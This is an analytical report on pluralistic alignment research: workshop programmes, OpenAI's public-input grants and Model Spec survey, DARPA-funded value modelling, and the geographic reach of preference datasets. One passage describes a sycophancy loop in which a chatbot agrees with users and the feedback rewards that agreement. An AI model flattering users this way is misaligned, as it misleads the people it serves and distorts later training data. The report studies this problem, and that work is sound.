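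The reinforcement-learning researchers in Vancouver took up agents easily because their field has always dealt with systems that act repeatedly. Kasirzadeh meant her value cards to cover groups of interacting AI systems as well as single ones. The neglect of agents therefore seems to come more from people who study chatbots than from machine learning as a whole. If so, the workshop committee's shift from general machine learning to language technology between 2024 and 2026 matters more than the overall share of computer scientists on it.

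The data explanation is strongest for long-term effects. Wu and Bodhwani point out that researchers can distinguish disagreement between people from change within one person by observing the same people repeatedly, but a long record takes years to build. Some researchers have made proposals without waiting for one. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, argues that training toward a fixed set of preferences risks "value lock-in", in which a model keeps enforcing today's norms after society's norms have changed. She proposes a modular pipeline for updating a pluralistic model as norms change.

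The risk grows if models also influence the preferences that developers collect. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* describes a loop in which a chatbot agrees with its users, their feedback rewards the agreement, and the next model learns from that feedback. The regular updating that Freedman proposes would not break this loop by itself, because the new preferences would partly reflect what the old model had encouraged. A single survey cannot measure the size of this effect, even with a carefully chosen sample.

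### Two alignment workshops in one week

Seoul hosted two alignment workshops within five days in July 2026. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), on the website of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a meeting about risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can). Its core topics include interpretability, robustness (whether a model behaves well under attack or in unusual conditions) and scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems whose work they can't easily check).

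| | Seoul Alignment Workshop, 6 July | Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Risks from advanced AI | Conflicting values among the people AI serves |
| Topics | Model evaluations, interpretability, robustness, scalable oversight, governance | Definitions, training, disagreement among annotators, interaction, ways to combine views, policy, applications |
| People on the programme | 11 speakers | 4 speakers and 3 panellists, as announced in June |
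| From government | Myuhng-Joo Kim of Korea's AI safety institute | None |

No one appears on both programmes, and governance is the only obvious subject they share. Each meeting left out problems that participants in the other would have recognised. Scalable oversight assumes a human supervisor, whose values may differ from those of other people the system affects. A pluralistic model also needs to withstand users who present a malicious request as one more legitimate perspective.

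The comparison has limits. The core topics are typical of the series, so the sessions in Seoul may have gone beyond them, and the workshop kept its discussions off the record by default. Eighteen names are also too few to show that the two communities are separate, and there were some connections between them. Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto spoke at the safety meeting and had co-written a paper for the 2024 pluralism workshop with Levine, Yejin Choi and others. FAR.AI also recorded Kasirzadeh's talk on value pluralism in 2024.

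The connections were stronger in Vancouver, but they came mainly through another workshop held the same day, Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR). According to NeurIPS, one of its aims was to bring together AI safety researchers and those who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Maarten Sap and Liwei Jiang helped organise SoLaR, and two of its other organisers, Choi and Valentina Pyatkin, were authors at the pluralism workshop.

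The SoLaR programme included speakers from both communities. NeurIPS's *Accepted Papers* (2024) lists invited talks by Zico Kolter on the robustness of language models, Rida Qadri on designing AI for a culturally rich world, and Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the PRISM dataset, on evidence about AI's effects on society. The panel included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on the dangers of advanced AI, and Margaret Mitchell, known for her work on AI ethics. Because SoLaR hosted this exchange on the same day, the pluralism organisers had less reason to arrange one of their own. Anyone interested in both subjects also had to divide the day between them.

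### How to tell the explanations apart

The organisers of SC4AI, the series on social choice and AI, had no better data than others but asked different questions. They included a mathematician and a philosopher, and they chose a question they could study with proofs and small examples. Their case suggests that discipline affects the choice of question, although a discipline may attract people who already care about that question. It also shows that the wider community did work on the subject, though much of that work went to a smaller workshop.

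The data explanation better accounts for the balance between the three forms of pluralism. Existing surveys suit two of them, and the third, Overton pluralism, was no harder to score once someone had paid to collect the views. But researchers also help decide what data exist. As Wu and Bodhwani note, people who rate answers cannot choose a view that nobody offered them, so a dataset can have raters from many countries and still contain a narrow range of opinion.

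The new datasets OvertonBench and PLURALEVAL provide views that people have supplied or checked, which allows a better test of whether a shortage of data held Overton research back. If it did, the number of Overton papers should rise after the datasets' release, among language researchers and others alike. If the number barely changes, the shortage was not the main obstacle. A fair count would have to include Overton papers from earlier years that had no human reference. Otherwise, part of the rise would come from the new datasets making papers eligible.

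The data that researchers leave unused would be equally good evidence. If political scientists use the published votes from Collective Constitutional AI while machine-learning researchers with the same access use only preference ratings, discipline is the more likely cause of the difference. Researchers would need to compare people with similar funding, since a grant for one kind of project could produce the same pattern.

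The most direct evidence would be the workshop's records. OpenReview holds the submissions, and the organisers could publish how many they received and accepted under each of the six headings without naming rejected authors. Few submissions on policy would mean that the call had not reached people who work on it, or that they had no reason to send their papers to a machine-learning conference. If there were many but few were accepted, that would suggest the reviewers had narrowed the questions, most of whom in 2026 had submitted papers themselves.

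## Did AI companies and public funders steer the work?

Money could have shaped the community's questions as much as academic discipline or available data did. A company or government agency can pay for research, supply the models and data it uses, or decide which results reach a product. Neither edition of the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop has a usable list of sponsors, and we can't tell from a researcher's employer who chose the research question, so particular grants, datasets and product rules are better evidence.

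### Ten grants from OpenAI

In May 2023, OpenAI announced grants for experiments in which members of the public would help decide the rules for AI systems. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance chose ten teams, and each received $100,000. The teams' members came from 12 countries and worked in law, journalism, peacebuilding, social science and machine learning. This range of fields is much wider than on the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop's organising committees, where everyone worked in computing.

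The teams tried very different methods:

| Project | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Collective Dialogues | Held discussions that produced policy guidelines, with help from AI and experts |
| Generative Social Choice | Selected a few positions to represent a wide range of opinion |
| Inclusive.AI | Let people spread voting tokens over many statements to show how strongly they felt |
| Case Law | Asked experts in workshops which considerations matter in specific scenarios |
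| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Built a chatbot that turned people's responses to scenarios into statements of their values |
| Ubuntu-AI | Built a platform to pay African creatives who contribute their designs to machine learning |

Some of the money went to people in the pluralistic alignment community. OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*, a notice for an April 2024 event, names Andrew Konya and K. J. Kevin Feng as grant recipients. Both had papers at the Vancouver workshop that December. The Generative Social Choice project shares its name with a 2023 paper that Ariel Procaccia co-wrote. OpenAI also thanked Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Aviv Ovadya but did not say what they had contributed.

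Many teams found that opinions changed frequently, even from day to day, which is a problem for anyone relying on a single public consultation. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and this optimism was associated with more enthusiasm for how models behave. In the Philippines, a team from the news organisation Rappler had trouble transcribing discussions because speech-recognition tools handled local languages poorly.

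The Collective Dialogues team found that each guideline from its American participants had the support of over 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents. But every session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and a majority vote gave them a result they strongly opposed.

OpenAI set the general subject, as funders usually do. In its 2023 call, *Democratic inputs to AI*, it described the democratic processes as "complements rather than substitutes for regulation of AI by governments". It also asked applicants to explain their own choice of questions, which left them some freedom. The grants encouraged work on public input, but the recipients might have studied it anyway. Konya, for example, already worked on public discussions at Remesh.

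### A survey about the Model Spec

In January 2024, OpenAI said it was forming a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape its models. VentureBeat raised doubts in *Is OpenAI’s moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*. One way to test whether the effort was more than PR is to look at the team's later work on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave.

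The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) puts "root" rules at the top, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can set or change them. Developer instructions rank third, followed by user instructions and then by guidelines that a model can set aside when the context calls for it. A user can therefore ask for a different tone or point of view.

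OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which informed some of the changes announced in its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that February. *Collective alignment* (2025), a larger account that OpenAI published in August, describes an exercise that also involved about 1,000 people. They lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

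Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different behaviour. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions and the fourth with its GPT-4o model. Participants also gave reasons for their rankings, scored the answers against ready-made criteria and wrote criteria of their own.

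OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers by the rules in the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how much agreement chance alone would produce. If the figure counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would agree half the time. Four answers make six pairs, so 80% would mean that a typical participant and the ranker disagreed on about one pair per prompt.

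That is a fairly close match, but it may overstate how well the Model Spec reflects people's preferences. OpenAI had previously trained the ranker on data about human preferences, so the ranker could have predicted what people like without relying much on the written rules. Some of the rules are also vague. OpenAI's example is a line telling models to "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which different models could apply differently.

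Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI used two methods to turn these gaps into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and tested whether the ranker then agreed more with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against the participants' reasons. The second method is harder to use with more people, but the researcher caught subtler points. For instance, participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

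OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally against safety policy, product plans and practical limits. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected some. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports these three outcomes. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, quotes one adopted change and describes two proposals that were not adopted.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
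|---|---|---|
| Make clear that models may write political content for a broad audience, about any topic, politician or party | Adopted | The old wording left this unclear |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | More research and product safeguards needed |

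The adopted change was modest. The old rule already allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group, and the new one defines "general". The erotica proposal also fitted OpenAI's earlier intentions. Of the three, only the proposal on tailored political content would have required OpenAI to give up a principle, and OpenAI refused. It kept to that position in its *Political campaigning restrictions*, which prohibit individualised or segmented campaign messages even if a person reviews them before they go out.

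The refusal is easy to defend because participants ranked the answers to one prompt at a time, so they could prefer a tailored message without considering how millions of such messages might affect an election. OpenAI acknowledges that its study did not ask people to weigh such effects. A company that had promised to adopt whatever participants preferred would have had to follow their rankings anyway.

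OpenAI chose the questions and did not ask participants to approve the final proposals. It says it is less likely to adopt changes that sit higher in the order of authority. This puts the exercise at about L1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale of how much power an organisation has handed over, where L1 means the public gives advice when asked. Anthropic kept similar control over Collective Constitutional AI.

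The exercise was also less pluralistic than its size suggests. OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements with one another for future research. It raised the possibility of several sets of default behaviour for people with different values, but updated only one set in this exercise. OpenAI published the dataset of responses, so outside researchers can study the disagreements.

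A change to the document may not change a model's behaviour. *SpecEval* (September 2025), an audit of 16 models, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's own specification 79% of the time on average, and did worse on avoiding political manipulation. The audit came out too early to measure the survey's effect, but it shows that we can't judge the survey's influence on the model from its influence on the text.

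Mitchell Gordon was one of the survey's four core contributors. Given the name and the subject, he is probably the Mitchell Gordon who helped organise the Vancouver workshop and was later announced as a speaker in Seoul. If so, OpenAI drew on the community's expertise, but that would not show that it had any say in either workshop's programme.

### Does the work continue?

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company was still investing in "public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment". Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec. Outsiders can comment, but only staff from across the company approve the final version.

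OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the document now has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the order of authority was fundamentally unchanged, with root rules still coming only from the Model Spec.

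CNA describes the revision as part of OpenAI's alignment efforts and doesn't mention public consultation. The programme had OpenAI's stated support in March 2026, but it is unclear whether the team was still surveying people by the autumn or whether its earlier results influenced the five values.

### DARPA and the chosen decision-maker

*Value Kaleidoscope*, the 2023 paper that introduced the ValuePrism dataset, has the clearest link to public funding. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge support from the Allen Institute for AI and from In the Moment, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

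DARPA (2022) announced the In the Moment (ITM) programme for decisions that have no single right answer, such as whom to treat first after an attack. Experienced officers may choose differently in such cases, so an algorithm could not be tested against an answer key. DARPA instead wanted to measure how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of trusted people. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a score based on the attributes that guide a person's decisions. The programme focuses on a specific kind of trust, a person's willingness to hand a difficult decision to the system.

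DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work to understand how humans can develop* (2023) names Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology as the contractors identifying and quantifying decision-makers' attributes. Kitware, a software company, built systems meant to make decisions in line with human judgment. The first phase of the work covered triage for small military units. DARPA planned to cover mass-casualty events next, while Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a second phase in cyber security, where a system must balance confidentiality, integrity and availability.

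This goal suits steerable pluralism much better than the other two forms. Suppose one medic treats the most severe injuries first and another starts with the patients most likely to survive. A steerable system can follow whichever medic the commander names. A distributional system would imitate each medic some of the time, so who got treated first would depend on chance. An Overton system would explain both approaches and leave the choice to someone who may have only seconds to make it.

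ITM also chooses trusted decision-makers as the people its systems should imitate. That may be sensible for a medical team with a clear chain of command, but it gives the wounded no say in which medic the system imitates. DARPA's *When should machines decide* shows that the programme had advisers on ethical, legal and societal issues, so the agency did not treat alignment as a purely technical matter.

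Part of *Value Kaleidoscope* fits ITM's purpose closely. Its model, Kaleido, leaves conflicts between values unresolved, but an optional extension adds the values up:

V(a) = Σ R(v | a) × V(v | a)

For each value v, R is its relevance to action a, and V(v | a) is its valence, or how far it supports or opposes the action. Suppose someone is considering lying to protect a friend's feelings. If honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and a valence of −0.8, it contributes −0.72. If the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and a valence of +0.9, it contributes +0.72, and they cancel out. A user who doesn't want honesty to count can set its weight to zero, and the system then supports the lie. Adjusting the weights could also make the system imitate a particular medic.

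Sorensen and colleagues also found that the system's uncertainty helped identify situations that people consider ambiguous or controversial. This would be useful in ITM because a system needs to detect when its answer depends on whose judgment it follows.

The rest of the paper looks much less like a military project. Its situations, taken from the Delphi demo, include gambling with one's boss and honking at another driver. The team asked people to use the dataset and model only for research. Some of these researchers had already worked on machine moral judgment with Delphi before *Value Kaleidoscope*, so DARPA may simply have funded a group whose interests already matched its own.

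One acknowledgement can't show that defence money pushed the field toward steerable pluralism. Testing that claim would require comparing the acknowledgements in later papers on steerable, distributional and Overton pluralism. Even if more of the steerable papers listed DARPA funding, the researchers might have chosen the subject before they applied for the money.

### Influence through models and data

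OpenAI may have influenced how researchers measure pluralism more through GPT-4 than through its grants. GPT-4 generated the values in ValuePrism, which later teams used as a standard for judging other models. This influence didn't require OpenAI to approve any project. The researchers who built ValuePrism chose GPT-4 because, in their early tests, it listed a wider range of values than people usually did.

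Sorensen and colleagues acknowledged that the data might favour the values of majority groups. They also noted that they had trained Kaleido to predict whether GPT-4 would have listed a value, not whether people consider it relevant. To measure the difference, they collected 18 human judgments on each of 700 entries. Kaleido's relevance scores had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who thought an entry relevant, where 1 would be a perfect match.

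The list was still broad, with close matches for 97.5% of the human rights that the team identified in the UN's Universal Declaration. But a dataset that covers nearly every recognised right can still poorly reflect which considerations people find relevant in a particular situation.

Other companies contributed research and data. Researchers mainly at Google studied how people differ over what counts as safe, Meta produced the Community Alignment dataset, and Microsoft Research helped build Samiksha's evaluations in Indian languages. Xiaoyuan Yi of Microsoft Research Asia works on measuring models' values. NeurIPS lists Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy and Pierre Dognin, both of IBM, on two of the Vancouver workshop's papers.

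These contributions don't show what the companies put into their products. A company may publish a method it never uses in a product, or train on a dataset without announcing it. The evidence is better for Anthropic, which reportedly used one clause of the public's constitution to train a model it released, and for OpenAI, which revised its Model Spec. Each company decided how much of the public's advice to use.

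### Access, consultation and control

The case that company support made new work possible is strongest where researchers needed access to a company's systems. A university can survey a thousand people, but it needs the company's help to rewrite the rules for ChatGPT or train Anthropic's models on a new constitution. The OpenAI grants are weaker evidence because, although they paid for projects in places and disciplines that the workshops rarely reached, another funder could have offered teams $100,000.

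Critics could reply that companies supported the kinds of pluralism that required them to give up the least control. Letting users adjust a chatbot can make the product more attractive, and a company can ignore the results of a consultation. OpenAI's order of authority fits this description, since users have a good deal of freedom at the lower levels and OpenAI writes the rules at the top. This order also has a practical purpose, since a rule against helping to build biological weapons would be useless if any user could switch it off.

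OpenAI's political activity makes the criticism more plausible. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that included audits and incident reporting, and later proposed both, along with mechanisms for public input. OpenAI also lobbied the governor to veto the bill, which he did. Salvaggio acknowledges that the company may have objected to the bill's details or to state regulation rather than to the bill's aims.

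In the same policy document, OpenAI offered up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, for research that would advance the document's proposals. This offer gives the company a more direct way to influence research than the 2023 grants did, because applicants for those grants proposed their own questions. The offer came too late to have influenced the Vancouver workshop or most of the work that followed it.

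Taking OpenAI's money also did not keep researchers away from the question of binding power. Konya received one of the 2023 grants, and the following year he co-authored *Democratic AI is Possible*, which proposed the scale from advice to binding decisions. Ovadya and Kasirzadeh, whom OpenAI had thanked for their help, were also co-authors. These colleagues may not be typical of the researchers involved, but if the grants were meant to discourage such arguments, they failed with some of the people closest to the programme.

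There is therefore stronger evidence that companies controlled what was adopted than that they controlled what researchers asked. The claim that funding favoured personalisation has even weaker support, because testing it would require knowing who funded the main steerable methods and what those researchers would otherwise have done.

Governments could influence deployment without funding research. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions from proposals by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures. Some federal contracts would be open only to companies that had trained a model on one of the three. A company that declined would lose access to those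 contracts, whereas OpenAI lost nothing when it turned down its participants' request for tailored political content.

Two disclosures would help show how far funders steered the work. OpenAI could publish the subjects of all the 2023 grant applications, including the ten winning ones, which would show whether the committee passed over proposals for binding processes. DARPA could release the description of work in the contract that *Value Kaleidoscope* acknowledges. If DARPA asked for a system that users could steer toward a chosen person's values, it influenced the design, but if it only paid for research the team had already planned, its influence was much smaller.

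OpenAI could publish every Model Spec proposal from the survey, with the share of participants who supported it, the level of authority it would have affected, and the reason for the decision. Outsiders could then check whether popular proposals failed mainly because they were unsafe or because they would have reduced the company's control.

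## Did the researchers' locations decide whose values were studied?

The community's research groups, based mainly in North America and Europe, may have studied the values of the people they could most easily recruit or survey. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Seven of the nine organisers of the Seoul workshop worked in the United States, and the Montreal team behind LIVS recruited in Montreal.

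The claim combines two possible causes, where researchers work and whom they can reach. If location mattered more, researchers in the same place would tend to study the same populations. If reach mattered more, the populations studied would depend on the available surveys and recruitment platforms, wherever the researchers were.

### Four datasets

Four datasets recur in the community's papers, and two of them reuse opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, built from American polls by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation. Three months later, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,203 questions from Pew's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey,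 a long-running study of people's beliefs.

For the other two, researchers recruited people to judge chatbots' answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected conversations between paid participants and 21 language models. He He, who co-organised the Vancouver workshop, was a co-author. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran a large survey and then built the Community Alignment dataset.

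| Dataset | Built by | Countries and languages | Source of participants | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Stanford, with one author at Columbia | United States; English | 15 Pew polls | Typically thousands per poll |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Anthropic | Many countries; English, with one test in Russian, Chinese and Turkish | Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey | Thousands |
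| PRISM | Oxford and partners | People born in 75 countries; English | Prolific, an online platform for paid studies | 1,500 |
| Community Alignment | Mainly Meta | United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India; English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi | YouGov for the survey, a data-labelling platform for the dataset | 15,000 in the survey, 3,603 for the dataset |

Convenience shaped PRISM's recruitment even though the team tried to resist it. Prolific could match samples to a national census only in the United Kingdom and the United States, and its other workers were concentrated in Europe and North America. Kirk and colleagues therefore set up 33 separate country studies, with quotas meant to give each region of the world a similar share. Even so, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *PLURAL* that over 65% of the participants are white and over 40% came from the United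 States and the United Kingdom. The count of 75 countries is also based on birthplace, so someone born in Nairobi who lives in London would add Kenya to the count.

Community Alignment covers fewer countries than PRISM, but its sample is better balanced within each one. Two-thirds of its 233,319 comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. Meta paid its annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, while PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour. Agarwal and colleagues criticize Community Alignment for covering only three non-Western countries, though only two of its countries, Brazil and India, are outside North America and Europe.

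### Disagreement between countries and within them

Santurkar and colleagues compared nine language models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. For each question, they scored the match between two sets of answers as

1 − W/(N − 1)

where N is the number of options on the scale and W is the average number of steps one would have to move the first set of answers to turn it into the second. Suppose everybody answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always says "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that always says "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0. The Jensen-Shannon distance, used in the roadmap and in GlobalOpinionQA, would treat both models as equally wrong.

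On most topics, the models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. They matched the views of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons especially badly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match only modestly. A dataset from a single country was therefore enough to reveal serious disagreement, and to show that the models' answers were closer to some people's views than to others'.

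GlobalOpinionQA also revealed large gaps between countries. When Durmus and colleagues gave the questions to an Anthropic model, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

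Naming a country in the prompt brought the model's answers closer to that country's, but partly because the model relied on stereotypes. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, almost the same share as Americans. When told to answer as a Russian, the model chose "morally unacceptable" 74% of the time. It chose "morally acceptable" 0.5% of the time, compared with 42% of Russians. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which averages the answers within each country, hides this kind of disagreement among people in the same country.

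PRISM has evidence of disagreement both between regions and within a country. Mistral's 7B model ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, and a Llama model ranked seven places lower among Asian participants. Within the United States, no model could satisfy everyone. Participants would choose the most popular model's answer only 45% of the time when it was shown alongside three others.

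Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement within countries mattered more than differences between them, at least for ordinary requests. Each participant in their survey saw 20 requests, on topics such as travel and writing, and chose one of four answers to each. Most of the answer sets contrasted traditional with secular values, or economic and physical security with personal autonomy. Preferences varied widely within all five countries, but these two contrasts explained little of the difference between countries.

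If that result holds more widely, researchers would learn less by adding a sixth country than by hearing from a wider range of people in the first five. It may not hold for politics or religion, where GlobalOpinionQA found large gaps. Countries can also differ in their overall pattern of values even if they overlap on each question. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries a survey respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, because it could combine many small differences.

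### What a national average can hide

Treating a country as one culture makes it easy to miss errors about minorities. Errors about two groups of equal size can cancel out, as in the car-free streets example. Errors about a small group are even easier to miss, because the national figure weights each group by its size, as Wu and Bodhwani explain.

Suppose 80% of a country's people belong to a religious majority and 20% to a minority. In the majority, 60% want state schools to teach the majority's faith, compared with 10% in the minority. National support is

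0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

A model that treats the country as one culture reports 50% support whichever group it speaks for. It matches the national average perfectly, but it is 10 points too low for the majority and 40 points too high for the minority. In general, when the national figure is right,

e₂ = −(w₁/w₂) × e₁

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors for the two groups and w₁ and w₂ are their shares of the population. The minority's error here is four times the majority's because the minority is a quarter of its size. For a minority of 5%, the ratio is 19, so an error of 4 points for the majority can hide one of 76 points for the minority.

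Kirk and colleagues found a similar effect in real ratings. They simulated letting panels of 100 Americans choose the language model that everyone else would have to use, then measured how well the choice suited other participants. All-white panels appeared to do better for the population on average than representative panels of the same size, but they left non-white participants worse off.

### The move toward Asia in 2026

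Two projects in 2026 gave more attention to Asian countries. The first is PLURAL, by Agarwal and colleagues at Cornell University in the United States. They used the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and kept the questions about how people ought to behave.

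They then had language models turn each person's answers into training examples. A model would take details such as a respondent's age, education and views on obedience in children, and write a request for advice that such a person might make, an answer they would like and one they would reject. A second step expanded both answers and put them in the style of a chatbot. This produced about 500,000 examples, all in English.

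To test the data, Agarwal and colleagues trained separate versions of a small Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They compared each version's answers to everyday dilemmas with the country's scores in GLOBE, an older study of national cultures. Training reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%.

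They also recruited 176 people on Prolific to judge pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. Of these, 104 compared the model trained on PLURAL with the original Llama, and the other 72 compared it with a version trained on Community Alignment. The table gives the estimated probability that an evaluator preferred the model trained on PLURAL.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
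|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | Not tested | 57% |

The Brazilian results and the overall result against Community Alignment were not statistically significant. The test also used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so users would probably notice a smaller difference in ordinary conversations.

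The question evaluators answered matters more for pluralism. They had to say which answer was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, not which one they agreed with. Agarwal and colleagues chose this wording because their evaluators, who were mostly young and male, could not represent a whole country. But under this wording, a model scores well by sounding like the majority. An Indian Christian could correctly pick an answer as typical of India but prefer a different one. GLOBE has a related weakness because its scores come from middle managers.

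The trained models also resembled one another much more than the countries did. They preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles, or 30% with a different training method. This is consistent with the evidence that alignment training narrows a model's range of answers, so good data from 20 countries would not be enough by itself to produce 20 distinct models.

The second project is a shared task for competing teams. PlurVA-LLM's *The First Workshop on Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs* describes a single system that receives a scenario and a country's name and must give the answer most consistent with the preferences of that country's annotators. The Chinese part uses dilemmas from daily life, the Indonesian part is based on Pancasila, the five founding principles of the Indonesian state, and the Sri Lankan part requires value judgments in English and Sinhala.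 The scoring emphasises balanced performance, so a team would be unlikely to win by doing well on China alone. The organisers released this design months before the workshop, so it includes no scores.

This design starts from local material, whereas a translated American poll covers only questions that interested Americans. But it still treats each country largely as a unit. For example, the first principle of Pancasila is belief in one God, which is an awkward starting point for studying the values of Indonesian atheists. The description also doesn't mention Tamil, an official language of Sri Lanka alongside Sinhala, so a system might score well on Sri Lanka without handling a single dilemma written in Tamil.

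### Location or convenience?

The obvious objection to the geographic claim is that data from many countries was available early, and Western groups produced most of it. GlobalOpinionQA appeared a year and a half before the Vancouver workshop. Kirk and colleagues finished collecting PRISM's conversations in December 2023. PLURAL, which included tests in India and Japan, came from Cornell.

Esin Durmus worked on OpinionQA at Stanford and then on GlobalOpinionQA at Anthropic, which is also in the San Francisco Bay Area. OpinionQA covered only the United States, while GlobalOpinionQA, which followed within three months, covered many countries. The choice of poll, rather than location, can explain this difference, although a company with customers abroad may also have had more reason to look beyond the United States.

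PLURAL provides an even cleaner test, because the team and its location stayed the same throughout. Agarwal and colleagues could train models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe because survey organisations had already interviewed people there face to face. When they needed new participants to judge the results, Prolific had too few in either country, so this evaluation covered three countries instead of five. This is good evidence that researchers study the people they can reach. It also shows that who they can reach depends on the method, since a survey with trained interviewers can reach places an online platform can't.

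But recruiting in more countries would not have been enough. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 language models, answering in English, almost always leaned toward secular values and personal autonomy. A typical set of four answers from one model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time, so a participant in Lagos who wanted a religious reply to a question about grief would usually have had nothing suitable to choose. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers together and make them represent diverse values, coverage of traditional values rose to 60%. They used this method for Community Alignment.

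The researchers' backgrounds probably mattered in less obvious ways. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers among the authors checked the translations. They don't say this is why they chose those languages, but a team without a Swahili speaker could not have checked Swahili in the same way. ACL lists eight organisers for PlurVA-LLM, six of them at institutions in mainland China, Macau or Singapore. They included China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka in the competition, but none of them works in Indonesia or Sri Lanka, so location explains only part of the choice.

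The categories researchers use can also favour Europe even when nobody intends it. After picking their five test countries, Agarwal and colleagues filled the remaining 15 places by drawing from whichever cultural group had the fewest countries so far. They took the groups from Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's map of world values. Three of the map's eight groups are European (Catholic, Protestant and Orthodox), while Africa and most of the Islamic world share one. Because the researchers treated the groups equally, Europe got eight of the 20 places, counting Russia, and Africa got one.

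There is therefore a stronger case that recruitment decided whose values were studied than that the researchers' locations did. Western researchers did study values outside their own countries, but mostly in places that an existing survey or platform already covered.

### Populations still missing

Africa and the Arab world have the largest visible gaps. Community Alignment includes no country from either. PLURAL includes no Arab country and only one African country, Zimbabwe, and nobody from Zimbabwe evaluated that country's model. PRISM has African participants, but they all speak English and work on Prolific, which probably makes them unusual in their own countries.

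Much of the other work leaves out people who don't use English. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately wrote PLURAL in English to separate people's values from the language they speak. That makes comparisons easier, but a model may not show the same values in another language. Zhang and colleagues found that some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi than in English, so results from an English test could misrepresent the answers a Hindi speaker would see.

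Minorities are the easiest to overlook because their country may already be on the list. YouGov matched participants to the national population by age, gender, education and region in all five countries, but by race only in the United States. PLURAL's samples match each country's mix of sex, age and education, but not its religions, ethnic groups or languages. Communities that cross borders, such as Kurdish speakers, have no entry of their own in a dataset organised by country.

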